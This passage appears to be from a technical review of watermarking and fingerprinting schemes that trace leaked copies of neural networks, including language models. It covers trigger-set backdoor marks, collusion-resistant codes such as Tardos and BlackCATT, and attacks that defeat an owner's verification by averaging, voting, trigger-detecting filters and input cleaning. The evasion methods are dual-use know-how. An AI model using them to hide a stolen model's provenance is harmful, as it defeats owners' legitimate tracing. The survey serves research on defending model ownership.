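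ReLU(k − Zᵢ(x)) + ReLU(k − Zⱼ(x)) + Σ Zₜ(x), summed over all other classes t.

Z(x) is the list of class scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and k is a target score. Suppose k is 10 and a blend of a cat and a truck scores 7 for "cat" and 10 for "truck". The first term is then 3 and the second is 0, so the next adjustments raise the cat score, but the second term doesn't raise the truck score further. The sum at the end lowers the scores of the other eight classes. Since neither of the first two terms raises its score past k, both scores tend to settle near k. This puts the picture close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to the other.

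The owner does this once, then makes each customer's copy by picking a new string of bits and fine-tuning the original network until each trigger falls on the side of the boundary that gives the right bit. The triggers start close to the boundary, so small changes to the network are enough.

Here is an invented example with four triggers and two copies, where animals count as 0 and vehicles as 1.

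| Trigger lies between | Copy A answers | Bit | Copy B answers | Bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and truck | Truck | 1 | Truck | 1 |
| Frog and ship | Frog | 0 | Ship | 1 |
| Dog and airplane | Dog | 0 | Dog | 0 |
| Deer and automobile | Automobile | 1 | Deer | 0 |

Copy A's ID is 1001 and copy B's is 1100. If a suspect service answers "truck, frog, dog, automobile", the owner reads 1001 and looks up copy A. If the first answer were "ship", the first bit would still be 1, because a ship is also a vehicle. But if the thief has fine-tuned copy A and the last answer has changed to "deer", the owner reads 1000. That string is one bit away from both IDs, so the owner can't tell which customer leaked the network.

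### What 30 bits could withstand

Leroux and colleagues used 30 triggers, enough for about a billion different strings. They tested image classifiers on the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The last two rows of the table give the largest number of wrong bits after each attack.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to mark a copy | 2 seconds | 8 seconds | 47 seconds |
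| Accuracy before marking | 98.4% | 93.2% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy after marking | 98.6% | 91.8% | 77.5% |
| Wrong bits after fine-tuning | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong bits after resetting the last layer and retraining | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Marking one copy of the ImageNet classifier takes 47 seconds, so an owner could mark a thousand in about 13 hours. The loss of accuracy is a bigger drawback. Leroux and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on ImageNet, compared with the roughly 0.1 points they give as typical for BlackMarks, and every honest customer receives the less accurate network.

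Wrong bits matter more when there are more customers. Suppose a thousand other customers have random 30-bit IDs. If the thief's fine-tuning changes three bits, there is about a 0.4% chance that another customer's ID fits the answers at least as well as the true one. If retraining changes ten bits, about 49 other IDs would be expected to fit at least as well. The owner would still have reason to suspect a theft, but could not fairly accuse anybody. These figures are only a rough guide, because Leroux and colleagues measured the share of correct bits and did not try to identify one customer among many. They suggest adding redundant bits to make the IDs more robust.

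Other removal attacks gave mixed results. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately misleading inputs correctly, flipped about six of the mark's 30 bits on MNIST and ImageNet but had little effect on the CIFAR-10 mark. Pruning the least active units and then retraining the network damaged both the mark and the classifier, and the ImageNet classifier never regained its original accuracy.

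Adding random noise to every input damaged the watermark most, although it leaves the network unchanged. When Leroux and colleagues tried this, the ImageNet mark fell to 50% correct bits, which is no better than guessing. This is expected, because the triggers lie so close to a boundary that a slight disturbance can push them across it. Strong noise also made the classifier much worse at its ordinary task, which would make a stolen copy much less useful to the thief. Coarsely rounding the pixel values had a similar effect on both the mark and the classifier's accuracy.

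Leroux and colleagues think watermarking could help protect networks but is unlikely to be enough on its own. A watermark cannot prevent theft, and it does not help against a thief who uses the network privately, where the owner cannot query it.

### Per-copy marks in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on copy IDs concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train a network together without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data, and a central server repeatedly averages the changes and sends the result back. Every participant therefore holds a copy it could leak. The averaging also blends the participants' marks, so the server has to protect the marks as well as create them.

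*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TraMark, a system that gives each participant a separate trigger set. In most of the tests, one participant's triggers were 100 handwritten zeros, another's were 100 handwritten ones, and so on. Halfway through the training rounds, the server sets aside the 1% of weights with the smallest values. It trains the marks into these weights alone and leaves these weights out when it averages the participants' changes. It repeats the marking in every later round, because the participants' own training could gradually erase the marks.

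In tests with ten participants, TraMark traced 99.58% of copies to the right participant, averaged over four image collections. Accuracy was 0.54 points lower than without marks, and marking took 0.67 seconds per participant in each round. In a larger test, TraMark traced all 100 copies of an ImageNet classifier. However, the server names the participant whose triggers get the highest score, so it can name someone even when the suspect network has no mark. Xu, Hu and colleagues put the expected rate of such false matches at one in ten for a ten-class network. TraMark also reserves an output class for each participant, so a ten-class network with more than ten participants needs extra outputs.

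*EmbTracker* (2026) uses separate triggers for language models, combining a universal trigger with a word for each participant. A hash of the participant's digital signature determines which word from the model's vocabulary is used. An owner could first use the universal trigger to check whether a suspect model came from the group, then try the individual words.

Ngo and colleagues chose a shared set. They calculate the label for each trigger from the input and the customer's secret key:

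label = hash(key, input) mod c,

where c is the number of classes and "mod" means the remainder after division. The owner can recalculate any customer's labels and has to store only the keys. In a simulation with 100 customers and 100 triggers, each copy matched its own labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, it matched other customers' labels 10% of the time on average and 23% at most. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.1% and 2%.

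These figures look much better than those of Leroux and colleagues, but they are for a different kind of mark. Ngo and colleagues put the mark in a separate program that runs beside the network and replaces its answers when it receives a valid key. Fine-tuning the network cannot damage this mark, but a thief who takes only the network gets a copy without it. The owner must also find a way to send the customer's key to the suspect service.

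BlackCATT trains the labels into the network. By default, it uses 250 shared triggers for 20 participants in federated learning, and each participant's copy has its own label for each trigger. A label can be any class, so with 100 classes a trigger can carry up to 6.6 bits, compared with one bit in the scheme of Leroux and colleagues. However, a mistaken answer is less likely to count as correct, because there are no groups of interchangeable classes. BlackCATT also adjusts the triggers during training so that even small differences between the copies produce different answers. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that simpler training identified a single leaker about as well, but BlackCATT does better when several participants work together.

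The two designs can also be combined. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a pool of secret queries that have planted responses, and gives each copy a random selection of them. The owner sends a suspect model every query in the pool. Each planted response that comes back adds one point to every copy it was planted in, and the copy with the most points is the likely source. As with a shared trigger set, the owner sends the same queries no matter how many customers are under suspicion. The pool needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of copies. Researchers have also begun to mark individual users' copies of image generators, as in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

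| Scheme | Trigger sets | Triggers in main tests | Most copies in a reported test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCPT | Separate | 100 per copy | 2 |
| Leroux and colleagues | Shared | 30 | Counted correct bits only |
| TraMark | Separate | 100 per copy | 100 |
| Ngo and colleagues | Shared | 100 | 100 |

A hundred copies is realistic for hospitals or banks that train a network together, but a phone app would need far more. Leroux and colleagues' scheme is the only one in the table designed for that many devices, and no one has tested whether it can identify a single device.

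## What happens when several holders combine their copies?

If the owner made two copies from one original and gave each its own copy ID, their holders can subtract one set of weights from the other, and any difference comes from the marks. Identical copies don't have this weakness. Researchers call it collusion when holders work together to hide all their copy IDs. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, point out that one person can collude alone by posing as two customers.

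Colluders who know which weights carry the mark can damage only those weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding noise to the other weights too, to hide the mark's position. But colluders can also combine whole copies without looking for the mark, either by averaging the weights into a single network or by running all the copies and returning the most common answer.

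### A six-bit example

Suppose an owner has given four customers these copy IDs:

| Customer | Copy ID |
| --- | --- |
| A | 101100 |
| B | 110101 |
| C | 011110 |
| D | 111100 |

The owner reads each bit from the sign of a number calculated from the weights, as in the static mark of 2017. When A and B average their weights, the sign stays the same wherever their bits agree. Where they differ, in the second, third and sixth places, a positive and a negative number nearly cancel, and the one with the slightly larger magnitude decides the bit. The result could be 110100, which is nobody's ID. It is one bit away from both B's ID and the ID of D, who is innocent.

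Now suppose the mark is in the answers, and A, B and C combine their copies' answers by majority vote. The result is 111100, which is D's ID.

With longer random IDs, a perfect match with an innocent customer is unlikely, but merging copies still weakens the evidence against the colluders. Two random IDs agree in about half their places. A copy merged from two holders should match each colluder's ID in all of those places and in about half of the rest, or about 75% overall. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* reports matches of 71 to 77% across five marking methods when two holders averaged their image generators. With 20 colluders, the match fell to between 56 and 59%, compared with about 50% by chance for an innocent customer. Averaging hardly changed image quality.

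Colluders may also be able to choose whom to frame. In tests on marked audio files, *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that averaging two copies made tracing fail in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials. Colluders who knew the embedded IDs could weight the copies so that the result pointed to someone outside the group.

The evidence conflicts on how well averaging works against trigger-set marks. *OML* (2024) cites preliminary tests in which a language model's planted answers survived every merger that left the model useful. It treats two other attacks as stronger: majority voting, and answering only when all the copies agree. For image classifiers, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that averaging two copies damaged the mark more than any other change they tried. Both results could be right, because the networks and marks were so different.

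Giving each copy its own triggers works badly when holders put their copies' answers to a vote, because only one copy gives the planted answer and the others outvote it. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) therefore makes every pair of copies share at least two triggers. This takes at least N(N − 1) triggers for N copies, or 999,000 for a thousand copies. Three holders could still avoid giving a planted answer that only two of their copies share by answering only when all three copies agree.

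### Codebooks that reveal a group

An owner can instead choose the IDs so that a combination of a few of them reveals which holders took part. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) did this for marks in the weights.

Their codebook comes from a balanced incomplete block design, a way of grouping items so that any two appear together in exactly one group. Seven items can form seven such groups of three. Each group defines one customer's ID, with a 0 at the three places in the group and a 1 at the other four. For example, customer 6 has 1100110 and customer 7 has 1110001.

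To embed an ID, DeepMarks turns each 0 into −1 and builds a target vector

f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + b₇u₇,

where the b's are the customer's values of +1 and −1 and the u's are secret vectors at right angles to each other. It then fine-tunes the network with the loss

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f − Xw).

L₀ is the ordinary loss, w is the list of averaged weights from the marked layer, X is a secret random matrix, and MSE is the mean squared error. Training with the added MSE term makes Xw approach f and slightly changes the distribution of the layer's weights. The owner reads the mark by measuring how much of each u is in Xw.

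If customers 6 and 7 average their weights, the owner measures 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0. DeepMarks counts a value as 1 only if it is above 0.85, so these values become the string 1100000, with a 1 only where both customers had one. No other group of customers in the codebook produces that string.

A design with v places and groups of k supports v(v − 1)/(k(k − 1)) customers and can identify up to k − 1 colluders. Chen and colleagues tested DeepMarks on two small image classifiers, using a 31-bit code for 31 customers with k = 6. In 1,000 random trials for each number of colluders, DeepMarks identified every colluder and accused nobody else when there were five or fewer. Marking the classifiers did not reduce their accuracy.

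DeepMarks also tested averaging by three customers whose copies carried ordinary 2017-style marks. The owner could only guess which group of customers, among those that fitted the result, had colluded, and was right 3.84% of the time. DeepMarks' own marks identified the colluders every time, but the older method was not designed to find them.

The code is less practical for a large customer base. By the formula above, tracing five colluders among a million customers would require about 5,500 bits, if a suitable design exists. Detection also became much worse for small groups when the colluders wrote new marks into the same layer before averaging. The decoding rule assumes that colluders average their copies. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González consider such codes less suitable for trigger sets because it is hard to predict how averaging the weights will change the answers.

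### Tardos codes

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) introduced a code that does not require the owner to know how the colluders combine their copies. Such codes were developed for films, music and other digital content. The owner draws the IDs at random and later calculates a suspicion score for every customer.

To generate the code, the owner draws a secret probability pᵢ for each place i in the ID from a distribution that strongly favours values near 0 and 1. Each customer then gets a 1 in that place with probability pᵢ, independently of the other customers.

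When a copy leaks, the owner looks at the places where its ID has a 1. In Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues' account in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, a customer's score changes at each of these places by

+√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) if the customer also has a 1, and

−√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) if the customer has a 0.

If pᵢ is 0.1, a matching 1 adds 3 points and a 0 subtracts a third of a point. If pᵢ is 0.9, a matching 1 adds only a third of a point, because most customers have a 1 there, and a 0 subtracts 3 points.

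An innocent customer's bits are unrelated to the leaked copy, so the expected change in their score is zero. For example, with pᵢ = 0.1 it is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders' bits helped produce the leaked ID, so their scores tend to rise together. The colluders do not know the secret probabilities, so they cannot tell which of their bits are rare and therefore incriminating. The owner accuses everyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

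The proof that this catches colluders relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can produce only symbols that at least one of them received. If all of them have a 1 in some position, the leaked copy must have a 1 there too. Even under this assumption, the code is guaranteed to catch only one colluder. Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen (2012) note in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* that no scheme can guarantee catching the whole group from a single leaked copy.

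Tardos's original code has length

m = 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉,

where c is the largest number of colluders it has to withstand, ε is the permitted chance of accusing a particular innocent customer, and the brackets mean rounding up. An owner with a million customers might set ε to one in a billion, which keeps the chance of accusing any innocent customer to about 0.1%. For ten colluders, the code then needs 210,000 bits. Doubling the number of colluders would quadruple this. Making ε a thousand times smaller would add only a third.

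Later proofs allowed a much shorter code. Škorić and colleagues reduced the factor of 100 to slightly over 4π², or about 39.5, for large groups. Laarhoven and colleagues cite a later version with a factor of about 4.9 and a theoretical minimum of about 1.4, also for large groups. At that minimum, the example would still need nearly 2,900 bits. Tardos proved that the length of any such code must grow at least in proportion to c².

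Using an alphabet of q symbols can also reduce the minimum number of places by a factor of q − 1, according to results cited by Laarhoven and colleagues. Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007) extended Tardos's construction to alphabets of any size, and a classifier's list of classes can serve as the alphabet.

### Reading the code from a network's answers

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) applied a Tardos code to a digit classifier. Each trigger in a shared set is a position in the code, and the classifier's ten classes are the symbols. For each trigger, the owner draws a secret probability for every class and uses these probabilities to pick each customer's label. If the suspect network outputs y, the formulas above apply with the probability of y in place of pᵢ, and every output now changes the scores.

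One experiment used 100 copies trained with 1,000 triggers of random noise. When a single customer leaked a copy, the owner needed 18 queries on average to identify the copy, compared with about 600 when every customer had a separate trigger set.

Merged copies sometimes broke the marking assumption by giving an answer that none of the original copies would have given. This happened on 4.3% of the triggers when two holders averaged their weights and on 5.6% when six did. Pruning the merged network raised both figures to around 30%. The owner could compensate by sending more triggers, and the method found at least one colluder in every test. But tracing failed unless the copies had started training from the same initial weights.

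Each copy also had a mark in its weights. The owner assigned each customer a vector at right angles to all the others and trained that customer's copy to align with it. Averaging c copies leaves an alignment of about 1/√c with each colluder's vector (0.71 for two colluders, 0.41 for six) and about zero with everyone else's. The owner could identify one colluder from the model's answers, then use that evidence to ask for access to the weights and find the others.

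### When the participants train the network together

Federated learning makes collusion harder to deal with because the changes participants send to the server contain traces of their marks, and the server applies the average of those changes to every copy.

In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) tested their two marks in this setting with 100 participants and the same small digit classifier. The marks in the weights carried over almost unchanged. Training a copy to align with its own vector also cancels traces of other participants' vectors, because they are at right angles to it. After six participants averaged their copies and pruned the result, the owner could still identify all six without accusing anyone else.

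Merging two copies destroyed the pattern in the trigger-based marks, even though each copy on its own still gave the right answers to its triggers. The owner missed both colluders in 497 of 500 trials with pairs and identified no one in any of the 500 trials with groups of six. A lone thief who fine-tuned a copy escaped 84% of the time. Using separate trigger sets gave much the same results.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González suspect that the network memorised the triggers with a few weak neurons because the other participants' updates kept disturbing the neurons used for the main task. They added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network spreads what it learns over more of them. With dropout, the owner found a colluder in every trial.

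### BlackCATT

When Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues developed BlackCATT in 2026, they found that dropout did not solve the problem for larger networks. BlackCATT still uses Tardos scores, but it trains the copies to withstand averaging.

While marking participant j's copy, the server picks five other participants at random. For each of them, m, it averages the two copies' weights and checks the merged network's answers to the triggers. The extra term in the loss is

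L_CA = Σₘ min(CE(Wⱼ, θⱼₘ), CE(Wₘ, θⱼₘ)).

θⱼₘ is the merged network, Wⱼ and Wₘ are the triggers with each participant's labels, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far answers are from their labels. Only the smaller of the two losses counts, so the merged network does not have to satisfy both sets of labels at once. Training moves it towards whichever set it already fits better and away from answers that neither participant's copy should give. The full loss is CE(Wⱼ, θⱼ) + 0.1 L_CA, where the first term trains copy j to give its own labels.

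After each round of marking, BlackCATT also adjusts the triggers' pixels to reduce the combined loss of all the copies, keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The copies then need to differ less, so the marks disrupt the main task less. With one adjustment per round, the server needed 255 rounds before it could catch at least one member of a colluding pair about half the time. With five adjustments per round, it needed 125 rounds, but the network's best accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.5%.

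Networks that use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their average and spread, need a further term. As the marked copies become more different, their activations no longer fit the same rescaling, and an update that helps one copy can harm another. A version called BlackCATT+FR adds this term, which penalises differences between each copy's outputs and those of the average network on a set of ordinary images. The images need no labels and can be unrelated to the task. The experiments used 500 paintings.

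Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested two standard image classifiers: VGG16, which doesn't use batch normalization, and ResNet18, which does. The table shows how often the owner, using the final trigger set, failed to identify any colluder after the colluders averaged their copies.

| Network and images | Round of theft | Accuracy | Missed, two colluders | Missed, five colluders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
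| VGG16, ten classes | 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, ten classes | 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG16, ten classes | 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, 100 classes | 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet18, 100 classes | 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet18, 100 classes | 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

Tracing worked better with 100 classes, as expected with a larger alphabet, though the networks also differed. Early theft is the greater problem. Two holders who stole VGG16 after round 250 would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy and would always escape tracing. If the owner had kept the triggers from that round, 63% of such pairs would still escape, compared with 8% for ResNet18.

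BlackCATT also worked fairly well when colluders combined whole layers from different copies instead of averaging them. When colluders pruned the merged network and fine-tuned it on all their data, the owner was still likely to catch groups of up to three in classification tasks with ten classes, and up to four in tasks with 100.

### What BlackCATT can guarantee

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues set the accusation threshold with a formula from *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012) that limits the chance of a false accusation. The limit holds whatever the colluders do, but only if the triggers are independent of the participants' labels. BlackCATT weakens that independence because it adjusts the triggers to suit the labels.

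With the limit set at one in a million, the experiments produced no false accusations, but they included far too few trials to confirm such a low rate. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore also tested a limit of 10%. At that limit, the owner accused an innocent participant in at most 4.2% of trials after real leaks, and wrongly accused someone in 8.4% of tests on 250 unrelated networks. The researchers dropped an alternative setting for drawing the labels, which had worked best in the 2023 study, because it led to false accusations against particular participants.

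There is no comparable guarantee that the owner will catch anybody. The usual proof relies on the marking assumption, and BlackCATT only trains the copies to break that assumption less often. Its detection rates therefore come from experiments, which used image classifiers and participants with similar data. The scheme also needs a trusted server, because the server sees every copy and could help the colluders. It assumes that participants who steal the network follow the training instructions until then.

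### Making merged copies useless

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* describes a method that makes averaging break the network. The owner reorders, rescales and flips the signs of some parameters differently in each copy. These changes cancel out when a copy runs on its own, but the parameters of two copies no longer correspond, so their average is meaningless. In tests, averaging two copies raised a standard measure of image error from about 24 to 80, and three other ways of merging the parameters also ruined the pictures.

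This does not stop holders from keeping their copies intact and combining only the copies' answers. It also does not suit federated learning, where participants must be able to share useful updates between their copies, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out.

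## How can the holder of a stolen copy defeat the owner's test?

A thief with only one copy can also defeat the owner's test, without changing the network. The owner has to send the triggers through the thief's service, so the thief sees every trigger before it reaches the network and can change or withhold any answer before it reaches the owner. The owner sees only the reply and cannot tell whether it is the network's original answer.

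The owner's triggers arrive mixed in with customers' queries, and customers will leave if the answers get worse. Query-time evasion is therefore a trade-off between suppressing planted answers and preserving ordinary ones. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) uses the same criterion for success with language models, where the host of a stolen model has to make the owner's queries fail while keeping the model's answers useful.

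### Outvoting the marked network

In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) described two ways the holder of a stolen copy can defeat a trigger-set watermark test. A conference version was published as *Evasion attacks against watermarking techniques found in MLaaS systems* (Hitaj, Hitaj and Mancini, 2019), where "MLaaS" stands for machine learning as a service.

In the first attack, the thief steals networks for the same task from several companies and returns the answer that most of them give. Good networks usually agree on ordinary inputs. On a trigger, the other networks usually outvote the marked one. The same thing happens when colluders combine copies that have separate trigger sets. If the vote is tied, the thief's service picks one of the networks' answers at random.

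Hitaj and Mancini tested this with seven classifiers of handwritten digits. Each was over 99% accurate and had its own ten triggers, which were abstract pictures with randomly assigned labels. On its own, every network returned the assigned label for all of its triggers. The group of seven returned it for an average of about 25.5% of each owner's triggers, and a group of three did so for 34%. Hitaj and Mancini put the figure at around 15% for a group of seven ImageNet classifiers.

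They concluded that the owner could no longer prove anything, but that depends on how many matches the owner requires. The 15% is close to the one in seven that the random choice would produce if all seven networks disagreed. An unmarked ImageNet classifier would match a random label only about once in a thousand triggers. With 100 triggers, the owner could expect 15 matches from the thief's service, while an innocent service would almost certainly produce no more than one.

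With ten classes, the evidence is weaker. An unmarked network would match at least three of ten random labels about 7% of the time, so two or three matches are weak evidence of copying. But if the 25% rate held for 100 triggers, 25 matches would occur by chance only about once in 75,000 tests. The owner's best response to a vote is therefore to use more triggers and set the threshold according to the probability of chance matches. The matches are less convincing when the owner compares them with many customers' labels.

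Ordinary users lose no accuracy, since a group of good networks often does better than any one of them. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the thief needs several networks for the same task and must run all of them for every query. A survey, *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023), describes a version in which the thief takes the other networks from a public collection. That is easier, but if free networks are good enough to outvote the stolen one, the thief had little reason to steal it.

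### Recognising the triggers

Hitaj and Mancini's second attack needs only one stolen network. The thief adds a detector, a small classifier that judges whether each input is an ordinary picture or a likely trigger. The stolen network classifies the ordinary pictures. Refusing to answer likely triggers might make the owner suspicious, so the service returns a random class for them, which matches the planted answer only by chance.

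The thief can build the detector by training only three small layers on top of the stolen network's earlier layers, which already turn pictures into useful features. Hitaj and Mancini used equal numbers of photographs and abstract pictures, some generated and some found online. Training took 50 passes over this small collection, at under two seconds each on an ordinary laptop. Detectors built on five ImageNet classifiers were 93 to 96% accurate.

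Hitaj and Mancini say that the quality of service stays high, but they give only the detectors' overall accuracy. If the detectors were wrong equally often on both kinds of picture, between 4 and 7% of customers' pictures would get a random answer, and many customers would notice.

According to the survey, such a detector cannot stop triggers made with a pattern, with noise or from the network's ordinary kind of data, because the thief does not know what to train it on. This is too optimistic for patterns and noise, because a thief can also look for anything that differs from ordinary pictures, which requires no examples of triggers.

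### Cleaning the inputs

Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, did this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. They call the attack query modification. An autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures learns to rebuild what such pictures usually contain, so it tends to fade or leave out a logo or added noise.

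Cleaning every input would make the service noticeably less accurate, so the attack first picks out suspicious ones. If A(x) is the rebuilt version of input x and F is the stolen network, the service measures

- how much the picture changed, ‖x − A(x)‖², and
- how much the network's class probabilities changed between F(x) and F(A(x)).

The service cleans the picture and returns F(A(x)) if either number is higher than it is for 95% of ordinary pictures. Otherwise, it returns F(x). About 5% of ordinary pictures fail each test, so the service cleans between 5 and 10% of customers' pictures unnecessarily.

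Namba and Sakuma assumed that the thief had between 1 and 10% as many pictures as the original training set, or about 600 for handwritten digits and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. They tried nine kinds of trigger, and the table shows five of them on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the result of cleaning every trigger, including any the detector missed.

| Trigger | Detector caught | Planted answer survived cleaning |
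| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture with a grey "TEST" logo | 98% | 7% |
| Picture with added noise | 100% | 1% |
| Random noise only (DeepSigns) | 100% | 23% |
| Picture altered slightly to mislead the network | 100% | 73% |
| Handwritten digit "1" | 27% | 100% |

The attack was much less reliable on other collections. When the network's ordinary task was recognizing handwritten digits, 99% of the logo triggers still worked after cleaning. When the task was recognizing road signs, the detector caught only 14% of the logo triggers. The noise triggers of DeepSigns were the easiest to detect, since the detector caught every one in all four collections. Accuracy for customers fell by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by two to five on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

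The holder can also clean inputs with simpler methods that don't need an autoencoder. *ChainMarks* (2025) compares five watermarking schemes under JPEG compression, coarser pixel values and blurring. Leroux and colleagues added noise to their inputs for a similar purpose.

Namba and Sakuma responded by taking 30 pictures from the training data and giving them wrong labels without altering the pictures themselves. The thief sees the pictures but not the labels, so the detector has nothing unusual to find. With 20 queries, the owner could still separate the marked network perfectly from an unmarked one on all four collections. On their own, such marks disappear easily when the thief retrains or prunes the network, so Namba and Sakuma added a training method to make them last.

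### Filters built from the owner's own method

A court will want to check that the owner's triggers are genuine, so the method of making them has to be public, and the thief can read it too. *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2023) describes an attack that uses this. The thief makes triggers by the published method, collects an equal number of ordinary queries from customers of the thief's service, and trains a filter to tell the two apart. The filter checks each query before it reaches the stolen network, and the service gives a false answer to any query the filter flags.

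In an earlier version of the work, *Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2022), they set out how the attack depends on what the thief knows:

- If the thief knows the method and the owner's secret key, a list of the exact triggers is enough.
- If the thief knows only the method, a simple rule is enough against most published schemes, because their triggers are easy to recognise. They may consist of random noise, for example, or contain pixel values outside the normal range. Subtler triggers require a trained filter.
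- If the thief does not know the method but has seen some of the triggers, those can serve as training examples.
- If the thief has neither the method nor any examples, the attack does not work.

The first case arises once the owner has presented the evidence in a dispute. This is a serious problem for tracing with a shared trigger set, because a public dispute with one customer would reveal the triggers to all the others. The owner could hold back some triggers for later disputes, but these would gradually run out.

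The filter does not have to be certain about an input before the service acts on it. Suppose one query in 10,000 is a trigger, and an input has features that are 1,000 times as common among triggers as among ordinary queries. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a trigger is

(0.0001 × 1,000) / (0.0001 × 1,000 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.09.

A flagged query probably came from an innocent customer, but the thief can still falsify the answer with little loss of accuracy if the filter flags only a small share of all customers' queries. If that share is 1%, the false answers lower the model's accuracy for customers by at most one percentage point.

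To compare trigger designs, Li and colleagues defined a score,

CAS = 2 × (1 − max AUC).

AUC is the probability that a filter rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary input, and the maximum is over all possible filters. The score is 0 if some filter separates the two perfectly and 1 if no filter does better than guessing. Nobody can try every filter, so a measured score is only an upper limit on the true score. Li and colleagues used four simple kinds of classifier, and a better one might lower the scores.

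The tests covered noise pictures and pictures with extreme pixel values, a stamp or a faint hidden pattern. The filters recognised these better as the thief collected more examples. As a remedy, Li and colleagues proposed reversing the usual procedure. The owner picks ordinary training pictures as triggers and uses a hash function to calculate their labels from the pictures and a secret key. The owner then combines the pictures' hashes into a single number and publishes it with a time stamp, as a commitment to those pictures.

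In tests on three image collections, the filters could not pick out these triggers, however many examples they had. With 100 triggers, the marked networks were about as accurate as those marked with conventional triggers. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 92.40 to 92.47% for conventional triggers. But the remedy does not help once the thief has seen the actual trigger pictures, and it assumes that the thief cannot recognise pictures from the owner's training data.

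### What a filter costs the thief

Even when triggers are ordinary pictures, a thief can avoid giving the planted answers by getting correct ones from another source. Puah, Ngo and colleagues (2024) measured what the thief gives up by doing this in *BlockDoor*. They assumed the thief had a third of the original training data and built a separate filter for each of three kinds of trigger. All the networks in the table classify CIFAR-10 pictures and gave the planted answer to every trigger before the attack.

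| Triggers | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter | Triggers that still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures altered slightly to mislead the network | 84.9% | 84.8% | 12% |
| Pictures from another collection, some of which the filter had seen in training | 85.9% | 79.8% | 12% |
| Pictures from another collection that the filter had never seen | 85.9% | 77.9% | 83% |
| Ordinary pictures with random labels | 85.3% | 64.5% | 2% |

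With ten classes, 12% is little more than chance. The loss of less than 1% on ordinary pictures reported in the abstract applies only to the first kind of trigger. When the triggers are ordinary pictures with random labels, the filter passes each picture through a partly trained network and a second simple classifier, whose output shows whether the stolen network's label is wrong. This filter lowers accuracy for customers by 21 points. Using a larger collection of similar pictures reduced the loss to 14 points and left 7% of the triggers working. Either way, the thief's service is not much better than one they could have trained themselves.

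Filters depend heavily on the thief correctly guessing where the owner's pictures came from. In the third row, the thief did not foresee the source, lost eight points of accuracy and still failed to hide the mark.

Newer watermarks for image classifiers use triggers designed to be harder for a filter to detect. In *DeepTracer* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues shrink pictures from four ordinary classes, join them into one picture and assign it the label that an unmarked network would be least likely to output. They report that these triggers resist detection better than those of earlier methods. The picture is ordinary except for its arrangement, which a thief who has read the paper could presumably train a filter to spot by using similar composites. *ComMark* (2025) uses triggers made from ordinary pictures that have lost some fine detail to compression. This change is harder to see and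 easy to confuse with the compression that pictures undergo online.

The results are worse for the owner when the model generates images from written prompts. *Cert-LAS* (2026) reports a two-part check on two existing watermarks. The first part looks for words that do not fit the rest of the prompt. The second generates pictures with and without the suspicious word and compares how varied the two sets are. One watermark, WatermarkDM, scored above 93% on both parts. The other, SleeperMark, hardly changed the variety of the pictures and scored 2.45% on the second part, but its trigger words scored above 95% on the first.

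### Giving less away in the answers

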